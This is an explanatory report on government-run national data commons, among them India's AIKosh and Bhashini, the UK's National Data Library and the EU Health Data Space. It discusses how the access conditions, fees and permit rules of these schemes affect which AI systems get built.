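# Government-run national data commons and their influence on which AI gets built

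## What a national data commons is and how its data reach an AI system

A national data commons is a body of data that a government assembles or coordinates and offers to many outside users under stated rules. The data may be weather records, court rulings, hospital files or battlefield video, and the users are mostly companies and universities. India, the United Kingdom, China, the United States, South Korea and Ukraine all have such schemes, as does the European Union, though it is not a nation. Officials increasingly cite artificial intelligence to justify these schemes, because developers train AI systems on very large numbers of examples and governments hold examples that nobody else has.

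"Assembles or coordinates" includes data that hospitals or firms continue to hold. "Many outside users" excludes a database that only ministries consult and a private deal in which a health service gives its records to one company. "Stated rules" means that an outsider can find out in advance who may use the data, for what purpose, at what price and where the computing must take place. These access conditions can be very loose or very tight.

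Several neighbouring arrangements look similar:

| Arrangement | How it works | Is it a national data commons? |
|---|---|---|
| Open data portal | Government bodies list files that anyone may download and reuse | Yes, with the loosest access conditions. A commons can also hold data, such as hospital records, that no open portal could carry |
| Data space | Many holders in one sector keep their own data and share rules and software for offering them | Only if a government coordinates it |
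| Data market | Sellers offer data at a price, often buyer by buyer | Only if a government supplies the data and sets the terms of sale |
| Private dataset | One company keeps data for itself or for customers it picks | No |
| Volunteer project | People donate data to a non-profit, as speakers do to the Mozilla Foundation's Common Voice | No, however open it is, because no government assembles or coordinates it |

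Data spaces are hard to classify. According to the European Commission's *Data Union Strategy* (2025), the Commission put €336 million into 14 data spaces between 2021 and 2024. It now wants the manufacturing and finance data spaces to become market-driven. If they do, they may no longer count as government-run data commons, while the health data space still will.

### Whether "commons" is the right word

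Many scholars of the commons would object to the name. The ecologist Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that shared pasture ends in ruin, because a herder who adds an animal keeps the whole gain and bears only a fraction of the damage. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom replied that Hardin had described open access, where no rule limits anyone. Real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems often had members, rules and penalties, and some had lasted for centuries. From these cases Ostrom drew eight design principles, which Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, applies to AI. They call for:

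- clear boundaries around the resource and its users
- rules that fit local conditions and match taking with contributing
- a say for the people affected in changing the rules
- monitors who answer to the users
- penalties that rise with the offence
- cheap ways to settle disputes
- outside authorities that respect the users' right to organise
- nested layers of organisation in large systems

Copying data leaves just as much for the next person, unlike grazing a shared pasture. Hess and Ostrom (2003), in *Ideas, Artifacts, and Facilities*, nevertheless treated information as a common-pool resource. Garrido-Merchán, drawing on their later work, attributes this to the continuing labour needed to clean, document and host a dataset, which makes neglect a greater danger than overuse.

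Of the eight principles, a typical state scheme would probably do quite well on those covering boundaries, monitoring and penalties. It would usually fail the one that gives users a say in the rules, because a ministry or a parliament writes them. Garrido-Merchán thinks this principle separates a commons most sharply from a firm or a regulator. *Knowledge commons*, by Madison, Strandburg and Frischmann, likewise defines a commons by "institutionalized sharing of resources among members of a community", and people who only download a file are hardly members of such a community.

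Benkler, in *Commons Unmodified*, describes a line of work that defines a commons differently, as a resource that more or less anyone may use on equal terms, including government-provided ones such as highways. By that definition, an open data portal is a commons and a permit-only health archive is not. By Ostrom's definition, the portal is not a commons, but the archive could be one if hospitals and patients helped to write its rules.

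Policy writers use "data commons" even more loosely. *Building the U.S. Data Accelerator* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, applies the term to freely available data. The GovLab, a research centre, defines data commons as "collaboratively governed data ecosystems", but the 60 examples in its *Data Commons for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) include FineWeb 2, a multilingual dataset drawn from a general crawl of the web. The millions of people who wrote that text had no part in governing the dataset. It seems safest to treat "national data commons" as the name of a policy, and to check separately whether each scheme's users can change its rules.

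### Hard cases

A national library's digitised books count as part of a national data commons if the library makes them available. The National Library of Scotland does this through its Data Foundry, in formats ready for machine learning. No government assembled Harvard's release of nearly one million public-domain books, so it does not count, though a developer might find it just as useful.

Books are harder to bring into a data commons when a library let a company scan them. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that Google, in partnership with libraries, scanned a large portion of the world's digitised books, and that nobody can get unrestricted bulk access even to those Google thinks are out of copyright. A book can therefore be in the public domain, held by a public library and already digitised, but still not be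 part of any commons.

All of Us, a programme of the US National Institutes of Health, gathers health data from volunteers and aims to enrol one million. *Emerging Funding and Business Models for Data Commons* puts its funding at $1.5 billion over ten years. Common Voice also relies on volunteers, but the definition depends on who assembles the data and provides access to them, whatever their source. All of Us counts as a national data commons because a government agency does both, setting tiers of access for outside researchers.

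The Protein Data Bank, an archive of protein structures that anyone may download, falls just outside the definition of a government-run national data commons. Governments pay for much of it but don't coordinate it. Scientists deposit the structures, and an international partnership of research institutions runs the archive. It is still good evidence of what open scientific data can do for AI.

### Four routes into an AI system

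Data can enter an AI system at four points, and each suits different government holdings.

*Pretraining* is the first and broadest stage. A language model reads trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. Developers score it by its loss, also called log-perplexity:

loss = −(1/n) × Σ ln p(tokenᵢ)

Here n is the number of tokens and p(tokenᵢ) is the probability the model assigned to the token that actually came next. If it assigned "appeal" a probability of 0.5 after "the court dismissed the", that token would add 0.69 to the sum, compared with 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Training adjusts the model to lower the average. Volume and variety matter a great deal at this stage, so legislation, court rulings, parliamentary debates and digitised books are natural candidates. For a weather model, the equivalent is decades of observations.

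*Fine-tuning* is a later, smaller round of training that adapts the model to a task. Raschka (2026) writes in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that pretraining gives a model knowledge and the training that follows makes that knowledge accessible. Fine-tuning often needs examples paired with correct answers, such as tumour scans marked up by a radiologist or sentences with their translations. A few thousand good examples can be useful, and public hospitals and language institutes are well placed to produce them.

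*Testing* needs data the model has never seen. A file anyone can download makes a poor test because developers may well have trained on it already. Closed data are better for this purpose, and the European Commission expects screening centres to validate diagnostic tools on health records that never become public.

*Lookup* happens while the system is answering a question. A program searches a database and gives the relevant passages to the model, which writes its reply from them. The model itself does not change. Lookup suits facts that must be exact or that change often, such as benefit rates, official statistics and current law. When the White House asked Congress in March 2026 to fund federal datasets in "AI-ready formats", it spoke of using them to train AI. USAFacts, a group that publishes government statistics, welcomed the request because people increasingly get their answers about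 government from AI. Lookup helps answer those questions more directly than training does.

The route by which data reach an AI system also affects how much control a government keeps over them. A government can correct or shut off a lookup service within a day, but it cannot easily remove a court archive from a model already trained on it.

### The scarcity argument

Governments published data long before anyone trained a language model on them. The EU adopted its first directive on reusing public-sector information in 2003, the United States opened Data.gov in 2009, and the United Kingdom opened data.gov.uk in 2010. Early advocates mostly promised accountability and new businesses. Legislators later began to require publication. The US Open Government Data Act became law in 2019, and since June 2024 EU rules have required public bodies to release certain "high-value datasets" free and in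 machine-readable form, though the Commission concedes that member states apply the rules unevenly.

Generative AI created a new reason for governments to release their data. Models improve when developers train them on more text, but developers have nearly used up the finite supply on the public web, and governments have more. The European Commission made this argument in November 2025, citing studies that estimated public training data could run out between 2026 and 2032. In the United States, FAI's *The Data Crunch* urged the federal government to open its own data for similar reasons.

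The dates come from *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the research group Epoch AI. The group estimated the stock of usable public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after adjusting for quality and for several passes over the same text. From the projected growth of training sets, it estimated an 80% chance that developers would fully use the stock between 2026 and 2032. The date depends heavily on how developers train. If they balance model size and data for the best result per unit of computing, the stock is enough to train a model with 5×10²⁸ operations, which the group expected in 2028. If they "overtrain" smaller models on more text to make them cheaper to run, they will use up the stock sooner.

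Officials who cite the forecast tend to leave out that its date had already been revised once. In 2022 the same group expected high-quality text to run out by 2024. It changed the date after other researchers showed that carefully filtered web pages could work better than curated collections and that models could benefit from training on the same text several times. Officials also tend to leave out that Villalobos and colleagues expected developers to find ways around the shortage and never predicted a halt.

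The text does not appear to have run out as of December 2026, the early edge of the forecast's interval, though outsiders cannot be certain because developers do not publish the size of their training sets. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released this year took under 10²⁶ operations, about a five-hundredth of the level at which the text would run out. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, and the balanced recipe uses about 20 tokens per parameter. At 10²⁶ operations, that implies about 18 trillion tokens, or 6% of the estimated stock. Using ten times as many tokens per parameter raises the figure to about 58 trillion, or 19%. The recipe assumes that models use all their parameters for every token, which many current ones do not, so only the order of magnitude of these estimates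 is meaningful. A reply to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, also noted that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's largest models to exceed 10²⁶ operations.

Pretraining is also still improving, though it seemed to stall for a while. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) relayed reports that larger runs were disappointing, mostly because good data had run short. Pachocki (2026) then published the loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. Cotra and Denain (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that this loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. This means the typical probability a model gives to the correct next token used to rise by about 2% a year and now rises by about 17%.

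The evidence is limited because OpenAI measured the loss on a small sample of its own code. The philosopher Toby Ord also worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, though Mowshowitz (2026), who reports this worry in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, doubts it. The curve also doesn't show whether the gains came from new human text, machine-written text or better methods.

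Some ways around a shortage of training data have clear limits. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports that when small models were trained repeatedly on the same 200 million tokens, the loss eventually began to rise again. Rewriting existing text by machine looks more promising. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) reports better results from a limited set of documents plus faithful rewrites than from the same quantity of fresh human text. That result comes from models of one or two billion parameters, so it may not carry over to commercial models. Verhulst's *AI summer, data winter* (2026) also cites a less favorable finding from Stanford's AI Index, that mixtures of real and synthetic data speed up training but do not beat good real data.

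A general shortage of text is therefore a weak reason for a data commons, and governments could do little about it anyway. A million library books, at perhaps 100,000 words each, come to about 125 billion tokens, or 0.04% of the estimated stock. The case is much stronger for particular kinds of data. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) lists non-English text, medical data, mathematics and high-quality code as acutely scarce. Chinese makes up only 1.3% of web content, according to Stan's *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* (2026), and Beijing plans to build national AI datasets by 2028. For a small language or a rare cancer, one public archive may hold much of the data that exists.

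### Three choices and three claimed effects

A government that sets up a data commons has three main choices: the conditions of access, how to curate the data and, where the data concern people, how thoroughly to anonymise them. Curation covers what to include, how to clean, label and document it, and what to take out. Anonymisation can remove details a model would learn from, because those are sometimes the same details that could identify a patient.

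Supporters claim three effects in return. The first is greater capability, meaning that developers build better models, or models for languages and diseases they would otherwise have ignored. This requires data that are both useful and new to the developers. The second is lower market concentration, meaning that a few firms account for a smaller share of AI development or sales. This depends on whether small developers gain more from shared data than large ones, which have the staff and computers to exploit any data released. The third is leverage, meaning that a government can make a developer accept a condition it would otherwise refuse by granting or withholding data. A government has this leverage only if the developer badly wants the data and cannot get a substitute.

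No single set of access conditions serves all three equally well. Free download gives a start-up the same files as the largest company, but a government can't threaten to withhold a file it has already released to everyone. It keeps some leverage only over data it has not yet released, such as next year's records or a live feed.

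## Open and registered catalogues in India and the United Kingdom

The simplest way for a government to share data is a catalogue, a website that describes files and lets people download them to their own computers. The UK's National Data Library is an open catalogue, which anyone can use without an account, while India's AIKosh is a registered one, where users must sign in first. Both also list some data that users have to request.

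### AIKosh

India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology launched AIKosh on 6 March 2025 with 316 datasets. According to Entrepreneur India's *Government Launches AI Kosha to Strengthen AI Development*, a major focus was helping developers build and check translation tools for Indian languages. Sachdeva, in *Accessing AI Data*, counted 13,970 datasets and 329 AI models on 2 August 2026. The catalogue now also covers agriculture, health, climate and transport, and its contributors include ministries, universities and companies.

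Two weeks after AIKosh launched, a minister set out its main rules in a parliamentary answer, Rajya Sabha's *Monetisation of Non-Personal Data* (2025). AIKosh carries only non-personal data, and nobody sells data through it. Each data owner decides who gets its data, subject to the National Data Sharing and Accessibility Policy of 2012.

Data owners on AIKosh choose between three access levels, according to Sachdeva. At the open level, any user can download the file. At the restricted level, anyone can view the data, but the contributor must approve a download. At the private level, only the contributor can grant any access. AIKosh therefore lists data that its contributors still control as well as open data.

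The Ministry of Agriculture, for example, holds the records of the Kisan Call Centre, a government telephone helpline for farmers. To offer them on AIKosh, the ministry must leave out anything that identifies a caller, describe the file and choose an access level. A developer in Hyderabad could then sign in, find the entry and experiment in AIKosh's sandbox, a programming environment that runs in the browser. If the ministry chose the open level, the developer could also download the file and might fine-tune a model to answer farmers' questions in Telugu. AIKosh has no role after the download. The sandbox is there for convenience and doesn't safeguard the data, because users can also download the files.

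The site may be harder to use at first than this suggests. Brajeshwar, a developer who described an early version in *AI Kosh*, found that most pages had little content and that datasets were hard to discover. The site still had some interesting material, including 218,000 sentences that IIT Bombay, a leading engineering university, had prepared from classical texts.

No Indian law requires ministries to contribute data to AIKosh. *Exploring a Regulatory Framework for Open Data in India* (Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation, 2026) explains that India has no open data statute, unlike the United States, the EU or South Korea. A government committee recommended a law and a regulator for non-personal data in 2020, but the government did not act on either. AIKosh therefore holds whatever ministries and other institutions choose to give it. Individuals cannot contribute.

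### Bhashini

AIKosh gets much of its language data from Bhashini, the government's language translation programme. IMPRI's *IndiaAI Datasets Platform (AIKosh) 2025* describes this link as particularly helpful to the catalogue's multilingual holdings. Bhashini began in July 2022 and provides translation and speech services to public bodies and other customers. By February 2026 it supported more than 36 languages with over 350 AI models, according to *Democratising AI in India* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, PIB.

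Bhashini had to create much of its data, because for many Indian languages there was no digital text or speech to collect. Its chief executive, Amitabh Nag, said in a December 2026 speech that people went into the field with pictures, recorded spoken descriptions of them and translated the recordings (IANS, *Data key to take language AI to every citizen*, 2026). This method probably suits languages that few people write, since nobody has to read a prompt aloud.

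Bhashini now relies on voluntary contributions and on campaigns run with state governments, some of them paid. Goa, for example, is collecting speech in Konkani. Nag described a cycle in which Bhashini gathers data for a particular use, tunes a model on that data and shows people the result, which makes them more willing to contribute to the next round. The services are therefore partly a way to collect more data.

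Bhashini has also moved its own systems onto Indian cloud servers and processors. According to an announcement published by Digital India, the government's digital programme, this keeps the language datasets, the models and citizens' use of them within India's jurisdiction. That can only be true of the copies Bhashini holds, because copies of any dataset it shares openly through AIKosh can be stored anywhere.

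### Data, computing and chosen developers

AIKosh is one part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (about ₹104 billion) over five years. The budget gives a good idea of the government's priorities. Sachdeva reproduces it from a parliamentary reply:

| Part of the mission | ₹ crore | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 4,563 | 44% |
| Foundation models (large general-purpose models) | 1,971 | 19% |
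| Start-up financing | 1,943 | 19% |
| Training and education | 883 | 9% |
| Applications | 689 | 7% |
| AIKosh | 200 | 2% |
| Safety, and overheads | 123 | 1% |

The computing money subsidises access to more than 38,000 graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that train most AI models. PIB gives the price as ₹65 an hour for each GPU, nearly a third of the global average. A developer who used 1,000 of them for 30 days would pay about ₹47 million, compared with roughly ₹140 million at the average price.

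The government also picks developers to build Indian models. It received more than 500 proposals and chose 12 in the first two phases. PIB calls all of them start-ups, but the list includes Tech Mahindra, a large IT company, and BharatGen, a consortium that IIT Bombay leads. Sarvam AI and Soket AI are also on the list. BharatGen launched its first model in June 2025. PIB's *AI-Driven Transformation of India’s Statistical and Data Ecosystem* (2026) calls it India's first government-funded large language model. The model covers 22 Indian languages and handles text, speech and scanned documents.

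Under the plan, Bhashini and the ministries supply data, the mission supplies cheap processors, and the chosen developers use both to build models that work in Indian languages. Sarvam's rivals can download the same open files from AIKosh as Sarvam can, but they can't join the 12 chosen developers unless they are selected. If the Indian government influences which models get built, it probably does so mainly by supplying computing power and selecting developers, with open data as a complement.

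### Who uses AIKosh

The government does not appear to have published a rule admitting or barring foreign firms. The nearest evidence is the Government Open Data License, which India introduced in 2017 for data that its ministries publish. It grants a "worldwide, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" for any lawful purpose, commercial or not, and does not limit the grant to Indians. A foreign firm could probably use openly licensed files on AIKosh. The contributor decides who can use restricted files, and a ministry could well refuse a foreign firm.

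There is little evidence of what users do with the data. By Sachdeva's count, AIKosh had 26,951 registered users and 55,706 downloads in August 2026, or about two downloads per user and four per dataset. At the end of 2025 there were nearly five downloads per dataset, so the catalogue has grown somewhat faster than downloads. These averages can hide a few very popular files, and a download doesn't show that anyone used the data.

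Sachdeva and the Cyril Shroff Centre for AI, Law and Regulation both report that Sarvam AI and BharatGen use AIKosh, and the Centre says the start-up Krutrim does too. Neither names a dataset that went into a particular model. Sachdeva also concedes that no data show whether AIKosh has helped anyone build anything, and that the ministry set no target to judge it by.

AIKosh also cannot have contributed very much to BharatGen's first model, which came out less than four months after the catalogue opened with a few hundred datasets. IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, is one of AIKosh's main contributors, so some of the data may have passed from the model builders to the catalogue rather than the other way. That data would still be useful to other developers, but it would not show that AIKosh made BharatGen possible.

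### The National Data Library

In early 2026, the UK government began turning its existing portal, data.gov.uk, into the National Data Library, and it launched the new version in June. The portal lists open data from departments, councils and other public bodies. The UK government's *National Data Library* (2026), a progress update from January, puts the funding at over £100 million. Responsibility for the library has since moved from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport (DCMS).

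Despite its name, the library holds almost no data. It links to files on other organisations' websites, as *The National Data Library* (Lanman and Panayotova, 2026) explains. About 80% of its listings come through "harvesters", programs that automatically copy descriptions from publishers' catalogues.

The law requires the Environment Agency, for example, to keep a register of permits to discharge waste water into rivers. If the agency decides to publish the register under an open licence, it would typically put the file on its own website. A harvester would then copy the description into the library's directory, where a developer could find it, follow the link and download the file from the agency's server without an account. If the agency later moves the file without updating its catalogue, the link breaks.

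In June 2026 the library's staff tested 250,260 links and found possible errors in 89,217. They contacted publishers, repaired some links and removed about 60,000, which cut the proportion of broken links from over 30% to about 7%. Much of that improvement came from deleting dead entries, so the library became more reliable without gaining much data.

The main new feature is a set of curated pages that group widely used datasets by theme, such as transport or land and property. In October 2026, an opposition MP asked how many datasets the library had made available to accredited researchers and to commercial developers, and how long they typically waited for access. The minister's reply, UK Parliament's *Research* (2026), gave neither figure but listed over 80 new collection pages and more than 46,000 other datasets, all open to everyone. Most need no approval, so there is no wait. A few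 require a licence from the publisher, and the library directs users there but does not track what happens next.

*The National Data Library roadmap* (2026), from October, sets modest aims. Staff are rebuilding the search function, the harvesters and the ageing software underneath. Next they plan to make it easier to find APIs, which let programs fetch data directly. Help with data "beyond open data" is listed under "later", a heading for aims the government has not committed to. Hosting data, providing tools to exchange them and requiring public bodies to publish are out of scope for now, so the library depends heavily on what publishers already do.

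### Plans for weather and legal data

The most direct help for AI developers may come from two pilot projects that the government announced in January 2026, described in DSIT's *Targeted energy bill support and simpler access to legal guidance among plans* (2026). In one, researchers are testing how to convert data from the Met Office, the national weather service, into formats that suit AI tools. The other explores how to convert legal data from the National Archives in the same way, so that AI systems could give small businesses cheap legal help. The government estimates that unresolved legal problems cost these businesses £13.6 billion a year.

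The government does not seem to have said on what terms it would license the converted data. The terms matter because neither body provides everything for free. The UK's standard open licence does not cover information that a public body is allowed to charge for, and The National Archives' *exceptions to ogl* gives the Met Office as its example. The Met Office's pricing policy makes basic forecasts and severe weather warnings free to everyone, including companies that reuse them. A developer training a weather model would need far more data than that, and might have to pay for it.

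### Free or paid

In July 2026, DSIT's *The marginal cost restriction on public sector data re-use* (2026) asked whether more public bodies should be able to charge above marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more copy. Regulations from 2015 currently cap many bodies' charges at that level. If a dataset costs £2 million a year to maintain and another download costs nothing, the cap sets the price at zero, and taxpayers bear the full £2 million even if the main users are profitable companies. Ministers suggested that the rule stops public bodies from earning money from valuable data.

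Boswarva (2026), a long-standing critic of UK data policy, disputes most of this. The regulations cap prices but do not require anyone to publish data. They also exempt libraries, museums, archives and bodies that must earn much of their own income. Boswarva thinks those exemptions already cover nearly all data from the Met Office, the mapping agency Ordnance Survey and the Land Registry, as well as the public records in the National Archives. If that is right, lifting the limit would change little for the two bodies whose data the government is preparing for AI. It would matter more for departments and councils that now publish for free.

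Boswarva also points out that the information regulator has published only 12 decisions under the regulations in more than ten years, and only one concerned charges. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody has a reason to complain about a body that would like to charge but obeys the limit.

The argument about side effects seems stronger. A public body that sells a dataset has a reason to refuse freedom-of-information requests for it, because a free release would undercut sales. It also has a reason to shape the data around paying customers rather than the public task that justified collecting them. Boswarva would accept a narrower charge, in which the first customer pays to produce a new dataset and later users get it at marginal cost. The Office for National Statistics already does something like this for one-off requests. This would cover new data but not the upkeep of old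 data, which Boswarva thinks the government should fund.

### The Creative Content Exchange

The UK is testing sales more openly with cultural material. The Creative Content Exchange, which the government proposed in 2025, is a pilot marketplace where AI developers and others could license digitised works. The Museums Association's *Museums to take part in AI marketplace pilot* (2026) reports that 12 cultural institutions are taking part, including the National Portrait Gallery and Historic England. A team at the Natural History Museum is building the platform.

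The pilot is partly a test of whether anyone will pay. Officials told a House of Lords committee in January 2026 that they wanted to know whether public collections have commercial value, whether buyers and institutions can agree on a fair exchange, and whether pooling collections makes them worth more. Lisa Nandy, then culture secretary, called the holdings of bodies such as the National Archives, the British Library and the BBC a "gold-mine" and argued that a marketplace would help to set a fair price, since none exists yet.

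*How the Creative Content Exchange plays into UK AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, calls the idea promising but raises two practical problems. Small rights holders would still have to negotiate with large AI companies, and the exchange may not offer enough material to interest developers who need huge and varied collections. The Copyright Hub, a similar UK licensing website that ministers backed more than a decade ago, never became the general solution they had hoped for. According to the Museums Association's *Cultural industries must be protected from ‘danger’ of generative AI, says report* (2026), representatives of creative businesses told the Lords committee that the exchange must not undermine the licences those businesses already sell.

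Whether the exchange counts as part of a national data commons will depend on how it develops. In the pilot, public institutions supply the content and a publicly funded team is developing standard terms. *Creative Content Exchange*, published by UKRI, the state research funder that runs the programme, says the marketplace should be self-sustaining and commercially independent by 2030. By then it might be an ordinary data market with museums among the sellers.

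### What each government controls after a download

| | AIKosh | National Data Library |
|---|---|---|
| Where the file usually sits | On AIKosh or another government platform | On the publisher's website |
| Before downloading | Sign in, and ask the contributor if access is restricted | Usually nothing |
| Who sets the terms | The data owner | The publisher |
| Price | Free | Usually free, though some publishers charge |
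| What the operator knows about users | Who registered, and how many downloads there were | Very little about who they are |

Users have little say in either scheme's rules. In the UK, they can send feedback, suggest datasets and comment on draft collection pages. An expert group with members from industry, academia and civil society advised on the library's design, but the UK government's *National Data Library Expert Advisory Group* (2026) records that the group ended in September 2026. In India, institutions that contribute data can set conditions on their own files, but people who only download data can't.

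The two governments have similarly little control over an openly licensed file once a developer has downloaded it. Neither can decide where the computing takes place or what the model is for, and taking the file off a website does not delete existing copies. The licences may require the developer to credit the source, but a chatbot trained on thousands of datasets does not show which ones were used, so the government would usually learn of a breach only if the developer disclosed its training data.

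India's sign-in requirement adds limited control. The operator can see who downloaded a file and could presumably close an account, but the Indian open licence lets users republish the data, so a registered user can lawfully pass a file to any number of unregistered ones. The restricted level gives contributors more control because they can refuse a request or demand a promise about how the developer will use the data, although after the download they have only that promise to rely on.

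A government keeps more control over data when users look it up than when they download it. India's statistics office has offered lookup of official statistics since February 2026, through a test server that AI tools can query directly using a standard connection called the Model Context Protocol. According to PIB, the server covers 21 statistical products, and users do not have to download large files. The office could block a user, but the user would keep any answers they had already saved.

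India is considering tighter controls on some other data. In July 2026 the technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, raised the possibility of a pilot "data trust" at IIT Hyderabad (IANS, *Govt considers pilot AI data trust at IIT Hyderabad*, 2026). It would hold datasets for particular industries and set rules for how start-ups, researchers and companies use them. How much the trust would add to AIKosh's restricted level depends on whether users could still take copies away.

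Detailed health records are unsuitable for a download catalogue because anyone who identified a patient in a released file could share what they found. The UK is building a separate Health Data Research Service, intended as a single secure point of access to health data from across the country. It is funded with up to £600 million from the government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, as much as six times the sum announced for the National Data Library. The government planned to start delivering the service by December 2026 and to have it fully working in December 2030.

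## Permits and secure computing in the European Union

The European Union is preparing to let AI developers use detailed health records without giving them copies. Under the European Health Data Space, a developer will apply to a public authority for a permit, analyse the records in a computer system that the authority controls, and take away only results that the authority has checked.

The European Union created the scheme through Regulation 2025/327, which it adopted in February 2025. The regulation's rules on "secondary use" cover the use of health data for purposes such as research, policy or product development rather than to treat the patient. Most of these rules take effect on 26 March 2029, so nobody can apply for data yet. From then on, hospitals, insurers, disease registries, device makers and others must supply data when an authority asks for them. This duty extends to five more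 kinds of data on 26 March 2031: genetic data, other molecular data, data from clinical trials, data from research cohorts and surveys, and data on social, environmental and behavioural influences on health.

The European Commission's March 2031 date for medical images applies to exchanging them between countries to treat patients. Scans in a patient's electronic record seem to fall under the 2029 date for developers.

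The duty to supply data makes this scheme much stronger than AIKosh or the UK's National Data Library, which depend on what contributors choose to offer. The regulation exempts only individual researchers and very small firms, and member states can remove that exemption. A company cannot refuse simply because its data contain trade secrets. The authority decides how to protect the secrets, and it must reject the application if it cannot protect them satisfactorily.

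### From application to access

Suppose a start-up in Lisbon wants to train a model to spot early pancreatic cancer on CT scans, using records from Portugal and Finland. It could send a single application to Portugal's health data access body, which issues permits, and the system would forward it to Finland's. Each body decides about its own country's data and may recognise the other's permit, but does not have to.

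The start-up must name everyone who will see the data, explain the intended use and its benefit, specify the records it wants, and describe the software and computing power it needs. It must also explain why anonymised data would not be enough. It might argue that anonymisation would blur the dates and rare features that the model has to learn. If the access body agrees, it provides pseudonymised records, which carry codes instead of names. Only the access body or a trusted third party can trace a code back to a patient.

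The regulation lists six permitted purposes. It reserves public health, policymaking and official statistics for public bodies and those working on their behalf. Companies can apply to use data for health education, improving care, or scientific research, which expressly includes product development and "training, testing and evaluation of algorithms". The research must also contribute to public health or to the quality and safety of care, and aim to benefit people such as patients and doctors. The cancer model would probably qualify, but a company that wanted hospital notes just to make a general chatbot more fluent probably would not.

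Some uses are illegal even with a permit:

- making decisions that harm a person or group on the basis of their health data
- setting the terms of job offers, insurance or loans
- advertising and marketing
- developing harmful products, such as tobacco, weapons or products that create addiction
- anything that conflicts with a country's ethical rules

A developer that breaks these rules, or tries to identify a patient, faces a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The access body can also revoke the permit and seek to bar the developer from the scheme for up to five years.

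The regulation sets a time limit for each stage:

| Stage | Normal limit | With extension |
|---|---|---|
| The access body decides on a complete application | 3 months | 6 months |
| Hospitals and other holders hand over the data | 3 months | 6 months |
| The access body prepares the data and opens access | 2 months | Longer, if the body says so |
| Total | 8 months | 14 months or more |

A "simplified procedure" covers data from a single trusted holder, such as a large hospital with its own secure system. It may not lead to faster decisions. The hospital has two months to assess the application and the access body has another two to decide, compared with three months on the normal route. Any time savings would come after the decision, because the hospital prepares the data itself.

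Fees must reflect the cost of providing the data, including the holders' preparation costs, and must not restrict competition. The regulation sets no prices. Before issuing a permit, the access body must give the applicant an estimate of the fees and a chance to withdraw. Countries may offer discounts to groups such as university researchers and very small firms.

The start-up then works in a secure processing environment, a computer system in which approved users can analyse data but cannot copy it out. The people named in the permit log in with their own accounts, see only the records the permit covers and run their training code there. The system logs their activity. A permit lasts up to ten years and can be extended once by up to ten more. The data must be deleted from the environment within six months after the permit expires.

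An applicant who only needs statistics can skip this process and ask the access body a question, such as how many patients had a scan in the year before being diagnosed with pancreatic cancer. The body sends back the numbers, and the applicant never sees a patient's record.

### The patient's opt-out

The scheme does not require patients' consent, but they can opt out at any time without giving a reason, and can opt back in later. Opting out affects only permits that an access body grants afterwards. A patient who opts out the day after the start-up gets its permit could therefore stay in the start-up's dataset for ten years, or twenty with an extension.

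The opt-out has two other gaps. A hospital that no longer needs to know whose data it holds does not have to identify people again just to honour an opt-out. And if the data are not available in time by other means, countries may let public health bodies, and organisations working for them, use the records of people who have opted out. An ordinary company developing a product could not rely on that exception.

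### Taking a trained model away

When a user asks to download a file, the access body must check that it contains only non-personal data. This is manageable for ordinary research results. If a table has a row for one 34-year-old man in a small town, a reviewer can see that it identifies him and ask the researcher to merge some rows. A trained model is much harder to check. Models sometimes memorise pieces of their training data, but nobody can tell by reading a model's weights, which may be hundreds of millions of numbers, whether they encode part of a patient's record.

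Article 73, which contains the export rule, does not mention trained models. Legislators clearly expected some to leave, because they made training a permitted purpose and told access bodies to report how many AI applications developers build with the data. The most sensible reading is that a model may leave if nobody could reasonably recover personal data from it. That still leaves some important questions open:

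- What test must a model pass, and who has to run it?
- Is the developer liable if the access body approves a model and someone later extracts a patient's record from it? The regulation makes the developer the "controller" of the data in the environment, the party with the main responsibility under data protection law, so approval may not be a complete defence.
- Does the developer have to publish the model? Users must make their "results or output" public within 18 months of finishing. If that included the weights, many companies would have little reason to apply.
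- What happens to a model that has already left if the access body revokes the permit?

The Commission could answer some of these questions in the technical rules for secure processing environments, which it must adopt by 26 March 2027. *Technical specification for Health Data Access Bodies* (Lehväslaiho, Lodenius and colleagues, 2026) describes what such an environment should be able to do, partly to inform those rules. The specification is not binding and does not prescribe particular technologies. It also warns that technical measures alone can never make an environment completely secure. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission's proposed package of amendments to EU data law, could also change which data count as personal.

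For now, the export rule suits some kinds of AI work much better than others. Testing is the easiest, because a developer could run a finished model on the records and export its accuracy across 5,000 patients, a figure that reveals almost nothing about any of them. A simple risk score with 20 coefficients should also be fairly easy to check. A large generative model trained on doctors' notes would be the hardest case, since it can memorise the most and might repeat what it memorised in the text it produces.

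### Findata

Finland has run a similar system for several years. TNO's *The European Data Future* (2024) describes Finland's 2019 law on secondary use as Europe's first. The country's permit authority, Findata, handles requests for data held by several organisations, by private clinics, or in Kanta, the national system of electronic health records. It links the records and provides a secure environment for analysing them. Finland had seven audited environments when officials from other countries visited in 2023, according to TEHDAS's *Finland country visit factsheet* (2023).

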